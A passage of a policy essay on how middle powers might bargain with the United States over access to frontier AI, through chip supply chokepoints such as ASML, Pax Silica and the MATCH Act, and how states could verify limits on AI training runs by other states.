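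The UAE influenced American export rules as well. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers that limited their imports of advanced AI chips. The Trump administration scrapped the system. According to Leicht's *The Awareness Gap*, the immediate reason was an export deal with the UAE that the old rules would have prevented. He calls this the only semi-public case of a middle power bargaining seriously over AI. India was in the second tier, which threatened its plans for new data centres, but he saw no significant public reaction there. Few countries could copy the UAE, because most lack either the money to buy the chips or the electricity to run them.

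For a state with a serious security threat or few technical staff, aligning with a larger state may still be the best choice. It is quick, and someone else pays to develop the models. But the junior partner has little say when the larger state changes its mind, and may have to accept American standards and lose access to Chinese technology.

In the same essay, Leicht warned that Washington might one day control who could use frontier models through an API, though he thought the administration had little interest in doing so at the time. The June 2026 order was such a control, and customers in the UAE lost the two models along with everyone else. Chatham House did not list the UAE among the governments with access to Mythos Preview that month, though some recipients were anonymous. It also described the link between hosting AI infrastructure and being able to defend against cyber attacks as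 weak.

Chatham House advises aligned states to put their terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending it. A company's guarantee would offer little protection against an export-control order, so the US government would have to sign it too. These states also need their own specialists who can evaluate foreign systems and, if necessary, replace them.

The bargain probably limits what the UAE can demand on safety, because a government that plans to run half its services on AI agents could hardly threaten to ban the leading ones. The UAE places no binding duties on foreign developers, but it may not want to, so the absence of such duties does not show that the Americans prevented them.

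### National and shared models

A country that trained its own frontier model would no longer depend on a foreign developer's permission to use one. Leicht told Reed that a competitive project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He imagines Europe, Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea sharing the cost. He calls the figures educated guesses and expects the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

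Leicht's project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, roughly a hundred times the number planned for Noetra's cluster in Japan. Existing public programmes are also far smaller. The EU's tender for computing sites is worth €10 billion, and RUSI puts Canada's computing strategy at £1.1 billion.

Even with enough money, a new project would be vulnerable to US decisions. The US government could refuse to let Nvidia sell the chips. It could also cut off access to the American coding agents that now do much of the programming in frontier laboratories, which would put the project further behind from the start. Leicht expects Washington to have little sympathy for a foreign version of Fable that it could not control. It might respond with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and losing that intelligence would be a serious threat to European governments because of the war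 in Ukraine. Finance ministries would also be paying for a product with no clear buyers.

Leicht concludes that the project probably won't happen, but he considers it the only real protection if access to frontier AI becomes essential and the US becomes unreliable. The other strategies rely on one of these things not happening.

A shared developer would give its sponsors legal authority over a frontier training run. Of the sponsors, only the UK has any such authority now, and it is limited. But a shared developer would add a competitor to the race. The sponsors would also have to regulate a company in which they had invested $500 billion, so they might hesitate to delay a dangerous release.

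National projects with smaller aims cost far less. Japan is investing in Japanese-language models for government services, while France and Canada support Mistral and Cohere. Such models could reduce D by keeping some public services running if an American supplier withdrew, but they rarely end dependence on American chips or cloud companies. Chatham House does not expect the EU to become a frontier leader even if its members pool their resources, though it thinks collective action makes a single member harder to isolate or coerce.

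A foreign company may also buy a successful national developer. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and at the time people saw the price as a sign of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss. It recommends that governments review foreign investment in AI and give themselves the power to block such purchases.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

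Using an open-weight model is much cheaper than building a national one, and no foreign company or government can switch off a copy that a state already holds. A government can run several of these models on its own computers, adapt them to local languages and avoid relying on a single supplier. A hospital could probably tolerate using a model some months behind the best closed ones, but a team defending a power grid may not be able to if the attackers are using something newer.

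An open-weight model is free to download, but a government still needs chips, electricity and engineers to run it. Governments can combine suppliers, a strategy Chatham House calls hedging and recommends mainly for countries such as Japan and Singapore, which have the expertise to make American cloud services, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together. Hedging may still make Washington, Beijing and Brussels all suspicious of these countries, particularly if they use the combined systems for defence.

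A state that runs an open-weight model also takes over safety work that the supplier of a closed model would normally do, such as installing filters, watching for misuse and fixing faults. A government that promotes open-weight models to gain independence may also help spread dangerous abilities.

A state's access to future models is less secure than its access to the copies it already has. A developer can stop publishing its weights at any time, leaving the state with a model that falls further behind each month. Many of these developers are Chinese, and Leicht fears that governments which prepare too late will accept Chinese data centres and models on terms that tie them to Beijing, much as some accepted ruinous terms for roads and ports under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Running a downloaded model on a state's own computers carries less of this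 risk than using a Chinese company's cloud service.

Chatham House advises hedging governments to require compatible systems when they buy AI, set aside emergency money and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance. A government could also rehearse switching models by running a benefits office on an open-weight model for a week. Measuring how much work slows down or stops would give it a rough estimate of D for that office. If the office copes, a developer that hears about it has more reason to take a threatened ban seriously.

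## Control over chips and other supplies

A government that can do without a foreign model can threaten to stop buying it. A few governments could also threaten to cut off supplies, because companies on their territory make machines, materials and chips that American developers need. Each of these is a supply chokepoint, meaning that so few firms or countries control it that withholding it would slow everyone else. The Netherlands has used its chokepoint against China, partly at American request, but using one against the United States would be much harder.

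### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In a fabrication plant, or fab, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project part of a circuit pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the surface, repeating the process for dozens of layers. The projection step, lithography, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print finer lines than deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which use 193-nanometre light.

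The Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of EUV machines, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also makes most DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, though Nikon and Canon in Japan make some. Japan also supplies many other chipmaking products. Tokyo Electron builds machines that coat and etch wafers, while other companies supply the wafers and light-sensitive chemicals.

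Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no chip factory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Brookings says South Korea has a leading position in this memory. Assemblers then build the processors into servers, and most of the servers go to data centres that American companies own.

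| Stage | Main suppliers outside the US and China | What a buyer could do if they refused |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Nothing comparable is on sale |
| DUV lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Use Japanese machines for some layers |
| Other equipment and materials | Tokyo Electron and many smaller Japanese companies | Buy from American or European rivals for some products |
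| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Redesign the chip for Samsung or Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Buy what Micron, an American company, can spare |

China also controls supplies that the others need. In June 2026 it tightened its export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

The companies with the strongest positions in the chip supply chain sell to other companies in the chain, not to AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, TSMC sells to designers such as Nvidia, and many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. If the Netherlands withheld machines because an American developer had skipped a safety test, it would first hurt a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea that also makes chips for the developer's more careful rivals, and for phones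 and cars.

### What a government needs in order to withhold supply

A government first needs a law that lets it stop a shipment. The Netherlands works under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in June that this law requires export policy to be neutral between countries and officials to judge each application on its merits. He also said that an export control is not an export ban, and that national security is the decisive consideration. A minister could use such a law to block the export of a machine that might help to make weapons. A refusal meant to win access to an AI model would be much harder to defend in court. A court might uphold a safety condition if the government could show that a particular group of chips would probably be used to train a dangerous model, but few governments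 could prove that about a machine that will make chips for years.

The government also has to accept a loss for one of its own companies. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that would be a revenue loss of €4.6–4.9 billion a year. A dispute with the United States would put far more at risk, because customers outside China, including the fabs that serve American developers, provided 81% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

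Finally, withholding supplies works only if nobody else fills the gap. The Netherlands meets this condition for EUV machines. But if South Korea withheld memory chips, Micron would take the orders, and if Japan restricted Tokyo Electron's sales, the company would lose customers to its American rival Applied Materials.

### Dutch and Japanese export controls

The Dutch have barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Under American pressure, they introduced national licensing for advanced DUV machines in September 2023, according to *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*, a Reuters report published by ThePrint. The rules identify machines by the technology they use or by a performance threshold, according to CSIS's translation in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*. The government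 has since widened the rules several times, though the April 2025 extension was so narrow that ASML expected no effect on its business.

The Dutch followed Washington closely when they extended their export controls in September 2024. A US rule had required American licences for certain lithography machines with any American content, unless the country of export controlled them itself. The rule covered two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, and the Netherlands then added both to its own list. ASML's *Announcement* (2024) cites the US rule and explains that the company would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Dutch text on lithography adopted the American wording, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). The Netherlands regained the right to decide on each shipment by writing the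 American restriction into its own law.

The Netherlands had reasons besides American pressure. The government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) reports that Reinette Klever, then trade minister, said she had acted for security reasons and that the country's leading position brought responsibilities. Chinese companies had recently shown that they could make advanced chips by exposing each wafer many times under a DUV machine, so the older models had become more dangerous to sell.

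Japan also began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, after talks with the United States and the Netherlands. The rules did not name China. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan had tightened export licensing for three materials that the country's chipmakers needed. It cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating. South Korean factories kept running, and the companies and their government began developing other sources. Japan eased the restrictions in 2023, after relations improved.

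In 2019 the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, blocked exports of EUV machines to China, and this still limits the hardware available to Chinese developers seven years later. Without EUV machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to make AI processors with DUV machines. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

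China has partly adapted to the controls. By one estimate its fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. The controls may have sped up the shift to local suppliers, although the Chinese government had reasons to support its own toolmakers anyway.

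### The dispute over the MATCH Act

In 2026 the Dutch government began to resist. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April, would require the US government to seek much stricter controls from allies that make important chipmaking equipment. By default, officials would have to refuse applications to sell such equipment to China. The bill would also restrict servicing of machines that Chinese fabs already own. If allies did not agree in time, the United States could impose the restrictions on their exports itself. IO+ reports a deadline of 150 days and Hindustan Times reports eight months, possibly because the House and Senate started with separate texts.

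The Dutch object mainly to the last provision. They also want to keep judging applications one by one, and Sjoerdsma argues that the bill covers technologies with no use in making AI chips. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands would try to stop the act from taking effect even if Congress passed it, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supported him and said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. European ministers agreed that a common response would be important if the bill passed, but did not decide what it would be.

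At the start of December, Congress was about to decide whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

Since 2019, the Netherlands has shared the American aim of restricting what China can buy, but it disagrees about how far to go and who decides. The dispute is therefore a poor guide to how the Dutch would behave if they wanted something from American developers. It does show that a small country with an irreplaceable company can oppose Washington in public. It is not yet clear whether opposition will be enough, since Sjoerdsma has declined to speculate about which legal instruments he might use.

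### Why supply is hard to use against the United States

The United States has jurisdiction over some chipmaking tools made abroad because many contain American parts or software. ASML, for example, makes light sources in San Diego. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. It could use these powers to block supplies to a company that took part in a boycott. If the Dutch government responded with conflicting orders, ASML would have to break one country's law.

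ASML already faces this problem with China. A recent Chinese decree allows Beijing to list foreign organisations that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws, and to take countermeasures against those organisations. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, a company could be punished in China for obeying it or in the United States for ignoring it.

A refusal to supply machines also takes a long time to work. If a buyer plans to expand its stock of equipment at a yearly rate g, and deliveries stop, then after t years it will have this fraction of what it had planned:

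1 / (1 + g)ᵗ.

Illustrative growth rates suggest that Taiwan could slow American developers much sooner by stopping chip deliveries than the Netherlands could by withholding chipmaking machines. If fabs plan to add 20% to their capacity each year but get no new machines, they still have 83% of the planned capacity after one year (1/1.2) and 69% after two, and they can keep making chips throughout. If developers plan to double their stock of chips each year but deliveries stop, they have half of what they had planned after one year and a quarter after two. Buyers can also stockpile before a cut-off. According to IO+, China's main memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Withdrawing maintenance works faster, but even then IO+ expects yields in Chinese fabs to suffer only within 12 to 18 months.

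The United States could respond without any such delay, as it did when its June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off customers abroad. A supplier state's government would then have to explain to hospitals and companies why their software had stopped working, while the American data centres it hoped to influence were still running.

Taiwan could apply pressure fastest but is probably the least free to do so, because it relies on American support against China. TSMC is also building fabs in Arizona, which will gradually weaken Taiwan's position. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and most European countries depend on NATO. Brookings expects that Washington would use these security ties, and tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment, to discourage even a cooperative project among middle powers. A threat to withhold supplies would surely bring a harsher response. ECFR points out that the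 United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies.

### Pax Silica

Most of the states that control chokepoints have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest.

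The declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, is not legally binding. Its signatories pledge to reduce "coercive dependencies", cooperate on investment security and coordinate enforcement of their rules on sensitive technology. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology, and the text lists frontier foundation models as part of the supply chain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers this a reversal of the Biden administration's chip rules and noted in March that no licensing requirements were attached to it yet. When the order to Anthropic came three months later, the other members could not enforce access because the declaration promised only an effort to provide it.

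The EU joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, together with Germany, the Netherlands and Greece, according to RANE (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that joining contributes to Europe's technological sovereignty. France had opposed joining at first. It saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, though France disputes reports that it alone held up the decision. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that France wanted the member states to steer the EU's participation and wanted to know how the initiative would fit with the G7. Some governments also feared that the United States would try to divide them.

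The Commission obtained assurances on several of these points. EU participation does not affect European export controls or the EU's freedom to regulate, and the Commission must consult the member states regularly. But Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects to the procedure, saying that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and that nobody published an impact assessment.

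Other texts bring members closer to American policy. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories, but could not establish whether the department would send it. According to Brookings, the draft said that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation for AI cooperation, but Brookings warns that the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers.

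On 15 November the United States and nine other members went further in the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and called protecting them a shared endeavour. They also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on security and resilience. Japan and South Korea signed, as did the UAE, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The EU and the Netherlands did not sign.

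Pax Silica probably does more to tie its members to American policy than to help them resist it. It can help them against Chinese pressure, for instance by financing other sources of gallium, and a country with secure mineral supplies has less to fear from Beijing when it licenses its own exports. But the United States convenes the group and sets its agenda. Membership has not exempted the Netherlands from the MATCH Act, though it has not stopped the Dutch from opposing the bill either, so the ties are still fairly loose.

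### Supplies in return for access or safety

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers use these positions to seek a deal with the United States. They would keep supplying chips, and the United States would keep giving them access to frontier AI on equal commercial terms. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider, but expects that to change as governments recognise how powerful AI is becoming. It wants middle powers to act early, because their bargaining power will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

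Threatening to sell to China makes sense up to a point, because the threat needs an alternative buyer and China is the only other country with frontier developers. But carrying it out would mean lifting controls that the Dutch and Japanese governments have defended as necessary for their own security. Taiwan could hardly supply a country that claims its territory. The United States could also use its rules on foreign-made goods to obstruct the sales. And the sales would give a second group of developers more computing power, which could intensify the race that a government worried about frontier risks wants to slow.

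Forethought also suggests enforcing the deal with kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States would have to agree to this while it still depended on its allies, and it is hard to imagine an American president doing so.

A more modest bargain is easier to imagine. The United States sometimes needs a supplier's cooperation, for example to restrict the servicing of ASML machines in China. It could threaten ASML under American law, but the restrictions would be easier to enforce and less likely to end in court if the Dutch government supported them. The Netherlands could offer tighter servicing rules in return for a written guarantee of access to frontier models. Because the Netherlands would be offering something new, Dutch companies would not have to stop existing deliveries to American suppliers.

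Safety conditions are harder to obtain this way than access is. Every ministry and company in the supplier state benefits from access, and anyone can see when a developer withdraws it. The benefits of a safety condition are spread across the world, while the supplier state's own company bears the cost. The government would also have to check whether the developer had complied. Chip records could help it check limits on the scale of training, but not whether the developer had tested the model properly. The most realistic condition is probably early access for a government's AI institute, because it places little burden on the developer and the institute would notice at once if it stopped.

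The EU tried a cautious version of such a bargain when it joined Pax Silica. The Commission said it would seek confirmation that the United States would guarantee European access to advanced semiconductors without export restrictions. The request covered chips but not models, and relied on an American commitment from August 2025. The EU attached no safety condition to the supply of European machines. The UAE used money and energy, rather than control over a component, to win better terms on chips. The Dutch licensing rules concern the security risks of exporting machines and do not address the conduct of American AI developers.

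## Verifying limits on AI development abroad

A state that supplied chips or machines on condition that the buyer limit its training runs would have to check that the buyer complied. The United States and China would have the same problem if they agreed to limit frontier development, because each would suspect the other of training in secret. They have not agreed to such limits, but after their summit in September 2026 they settled on further talks and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a notification system but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Each government would decide what to report, so notifications could not show whether it was keeping to a limit.

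### What an inspector would have to find out

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. An inspector would need to know where the chips are, how much computing they have done, and whether it was for training or something else, such as answering customers' questions (inference). If the agreement allowed companies to deploy only models that had passed certain tests, the inspector would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed.

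*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the computing a state declares and the computing it hides. Inspectors can install equipment in a declared data centre, but they have to find a hidden one before they can inspect it.

For declared sites, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. The inspector works out how many operations a site's chips could have performed, subtracts the work whose nature is confirmed, and asks whether a forbidden run could fit into the rest. If a site has N chips that each deliver r operations a second for t seconds, and the inspector has confirmed a fraction v of the work, the site has not broken a limit of L operations as long as

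(1 − v) × N × r × t < L.

A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a site with 32,000 such chips can perform about 10²⁶. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, the inspector has to confirm 90% of the site's work. With ten times as many chips, the figure rises to 99%, so the inspector's job gets harder as developers build larger data centres. An operator could also spread a run over several periods, so the inspector would have to carry the total of unexplained operations from each period into the next.

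| Method | Input | Output | How it can fail | Readiness | Consent from the inspected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Production and sales records | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Smuggling; older chips that nobody recorded | Could start now for new chips | Needed to check chips on the spot |
| Satellite images | Pictures of buildings and cooling equipment | A list of likely data centres | Small or disguised sites | In use | None |
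| Electricity records | Data from utilities | Sites with high, constant demand | Other industries look similar | Usable now | The utility must cooperate |
| Site inspection | Access to buildings; cameras | A count of the chips and a check that they stay | Undeclared sites | Usable now | Full |
| Power meters, network taps and on-chip monitors | Power readings, traffic between chips, chip logs | The kind of work the chips are doing | Disguised work; tampering | Experimental | Full |
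| Re-running training | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Whether a declared run happened as described | Fake code or data | Experimental | Full, including access to secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Accounts from staff | Leads on false records or hidden sites | Loyal or frightened staff | Usable now | Needed for interviews only |
| Intelligence | Agents and intercepted messages | Leads on any of these questions | Others cannot check the source | In use | None |

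### Finding the chips

A registry tracks each chip by serial number from the factory to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work for new chips because so few companies make them and their main components. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as fast as the chip in the example above, a million could carry out about 300 runs of 10²⁵ operations at once.

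Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites holding only 15% of the chips.

Inspectors can visit a site to count the registered chips and leave cameras to check that they stay there. Alternatively, each chip could reply to signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server (300,000 km a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another machine reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the method probably needs chips with better security.

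The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require location checks on advanced US-made AI chips, according to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. The law is meant to stop smuggling. China would be unlikely to accept the same system as an inspection method if the chips' responses to these checks went to American servers.

### What outsiders can see

The size of a training run determines how visible it is. Assume that a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A run of C operations that lasts t seconds needs

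N = C / (4 × 10¹⁴ × t)

chips. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,200 chips, which draw 4.5 MW. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes that lawmakers or researchers have used as thresholds.

| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 MW | A ban in one proposed treaty |
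| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | The EU AI Act; a ban in one proposed treaty |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 MW | Californian and South Korean law |
| 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 | 450 MW | Bans in two proposals |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strictest of these proposals, calling for a US-Chinese coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the proposal would require monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100 chips.

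Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one open-source classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. But the difference has a physical explanation. A 10 MW site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres and needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are rare on buildings of that size. At 1 MW, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 MW, the whole site fits into a 12-metre container.

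A satellite could therefore easily miss a site built for a run of 10²⁵ operations, while a site built for 10²⁶ should stand out. But the developer can make the larger run less visible. Spread over a year instead of 90 days, it would draw only 11 MW. Split across ten sites for 90 days, it would draw 4.5 MW at each, if the developer can train one model across several places. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. More efficient chips would reduce the power further.

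These figures also assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a concealed facility with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000 chips for a 10²⁶ run. An agreement could make hiding a site harder by banning concealment, as some bilateral Cold War treaties did. Those treaties also prohibited interference with the other side's satellites.

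Electricity records can supplement the satellite images. Data centres use a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories show a similar pattern. The method also depends on the utility sharing its data, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the records.

Even a perfect list of buildings would not show what the chips inside were doing. A developer could break a limit of 10²⁵ operations using a tenth of the chips at a declared 45 MW site. Inspectors can use outside monitoring to decide which places to visit and to check whether a state has left a large site off its list, but they need equipment or people inside a site to confirm that it is following the rules.

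### Meters, network taps and re-run training

During AI training, a data centre's power consumption rises and falls about once a second, because the chips use more power when they calculate together than when they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on the site's power supply could recognise this cycle. The cycle's speed drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and inspectors could attach it without trusting the operator's equipment.

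In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways of hiding a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, inspectors who tested 1,000 innocent sites every day would have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

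In small-scale training, hiding the run also took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a developer hiding the equivalent of a 10²⁵-operation run would need 6,200 to 11,800 chips for 90 days, instead of 3,200.

These results come entirely from simulated data centres in which the main job used nine-tenths of the AI computing power. A forbidden run on a tenth of the chips would produce a much weaker signal at the site's main meter, so inspectors might need a meter for each hall or row of machines. Other work with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms.

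Kimpson and colleagues cite two other 2026 tests that took readings closer to the chips. In one, a very fast probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In the other, counters on the chips identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the operator disguised the most difficult kinds of work. The meter on the main supply is easier to protect from tampering than either the probe or the counters.

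Network taps copy the data that chips send each other, and inspectors can compare this traffic with the work the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues think some versions would work with existing chips, but nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only what its operator claimed. A simpler approach is to limit the connections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it cannot efficiently exchange with other groups the much larger updates that a shared training run requires. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

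Re-running training provides more detailed evidence. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data. An inspector picks a stretch between two saved copies at random, repeats it on other computers and checks whether the result matches the later copy. Suppose that false records cover a fraction f of the declared work, and that every false stretch fails the check. The probability that n random checks find at least one is

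1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At the 32,000-chip site, a hidden 10²⁵ run would take up a tenth of the work, and 29 checks would catch it with 95% probability. At a site ten times larger, the run would take up a hundredth of the work, and the inspector would need 299 checks for the same probability. These figures assume that every false stretch fails its check, which is optimistic because a developer could invent code and data that pass. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem.

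The re-run also needs a place where neither side fears theft, since the inspector would be handling the developer's most valuable secrets. Several proposals therefore include a data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

Inspectors could use a protected area of the chip, which runs only code both sides have approved, to confirm that a model in use is the one that passed its tests. It would show that the model's code and parameters match those tested, without revealing them. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state.

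Engineers have started to build some of this equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Lucid's site is the more informative of the two because that team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo's account gives no results for either project, and both use far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

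### Inspectors, staff and intelligence

States could use human inspectors before most of this equipment is ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with freedom to move around the premises and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Inspectors could then learn what a team is training from its messages, without having to infer it from power use.

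Long-term inspection of a foreign site has a precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors were looking for a large object leaving through a gate and did not need to read the factory's internal communications, whereas an inspector inside an AI company could remember an idea worth billions of dollars and take it home.

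Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal false records or undeclared sites. Both methods are inexpensive and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. It depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An engineer in a military programme may stay silent for fear of prison or out of belief that the secret project protects the country. Intelligence agencies can work without anyone's permission, but a government that accuses another using a secret source can rarely prove its case in public.

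Researchers disagree about how soon states could verify a limit. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that rules on computing in data centres were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers argues that states could check limits on AI development now. They differ mostly because they expect governments to allow different amounts of access. Harack and colleagues wanted a system that would work even where armies and spies use AI secretly, and the equipment for that needs years of work. Governments could start much sooner if they were frightened enough to let foreigners read their developers' messages.

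### Would Washington and Beijing accept inspection?

Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China would accept an enforceable agreement under present conditions. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to model weights and training processes. The events of autumn 2026 mostly support this view. In November, President Trump again rejected any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and President Xi agreed, according to the US Treasury secretary, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that they did not put this in writing.

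More has happened outside government. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how each country could turn its AI commitments into claims the other can check. Neither step commits a government to anything, but they could still shorten the delay if a disaster changed the politics.

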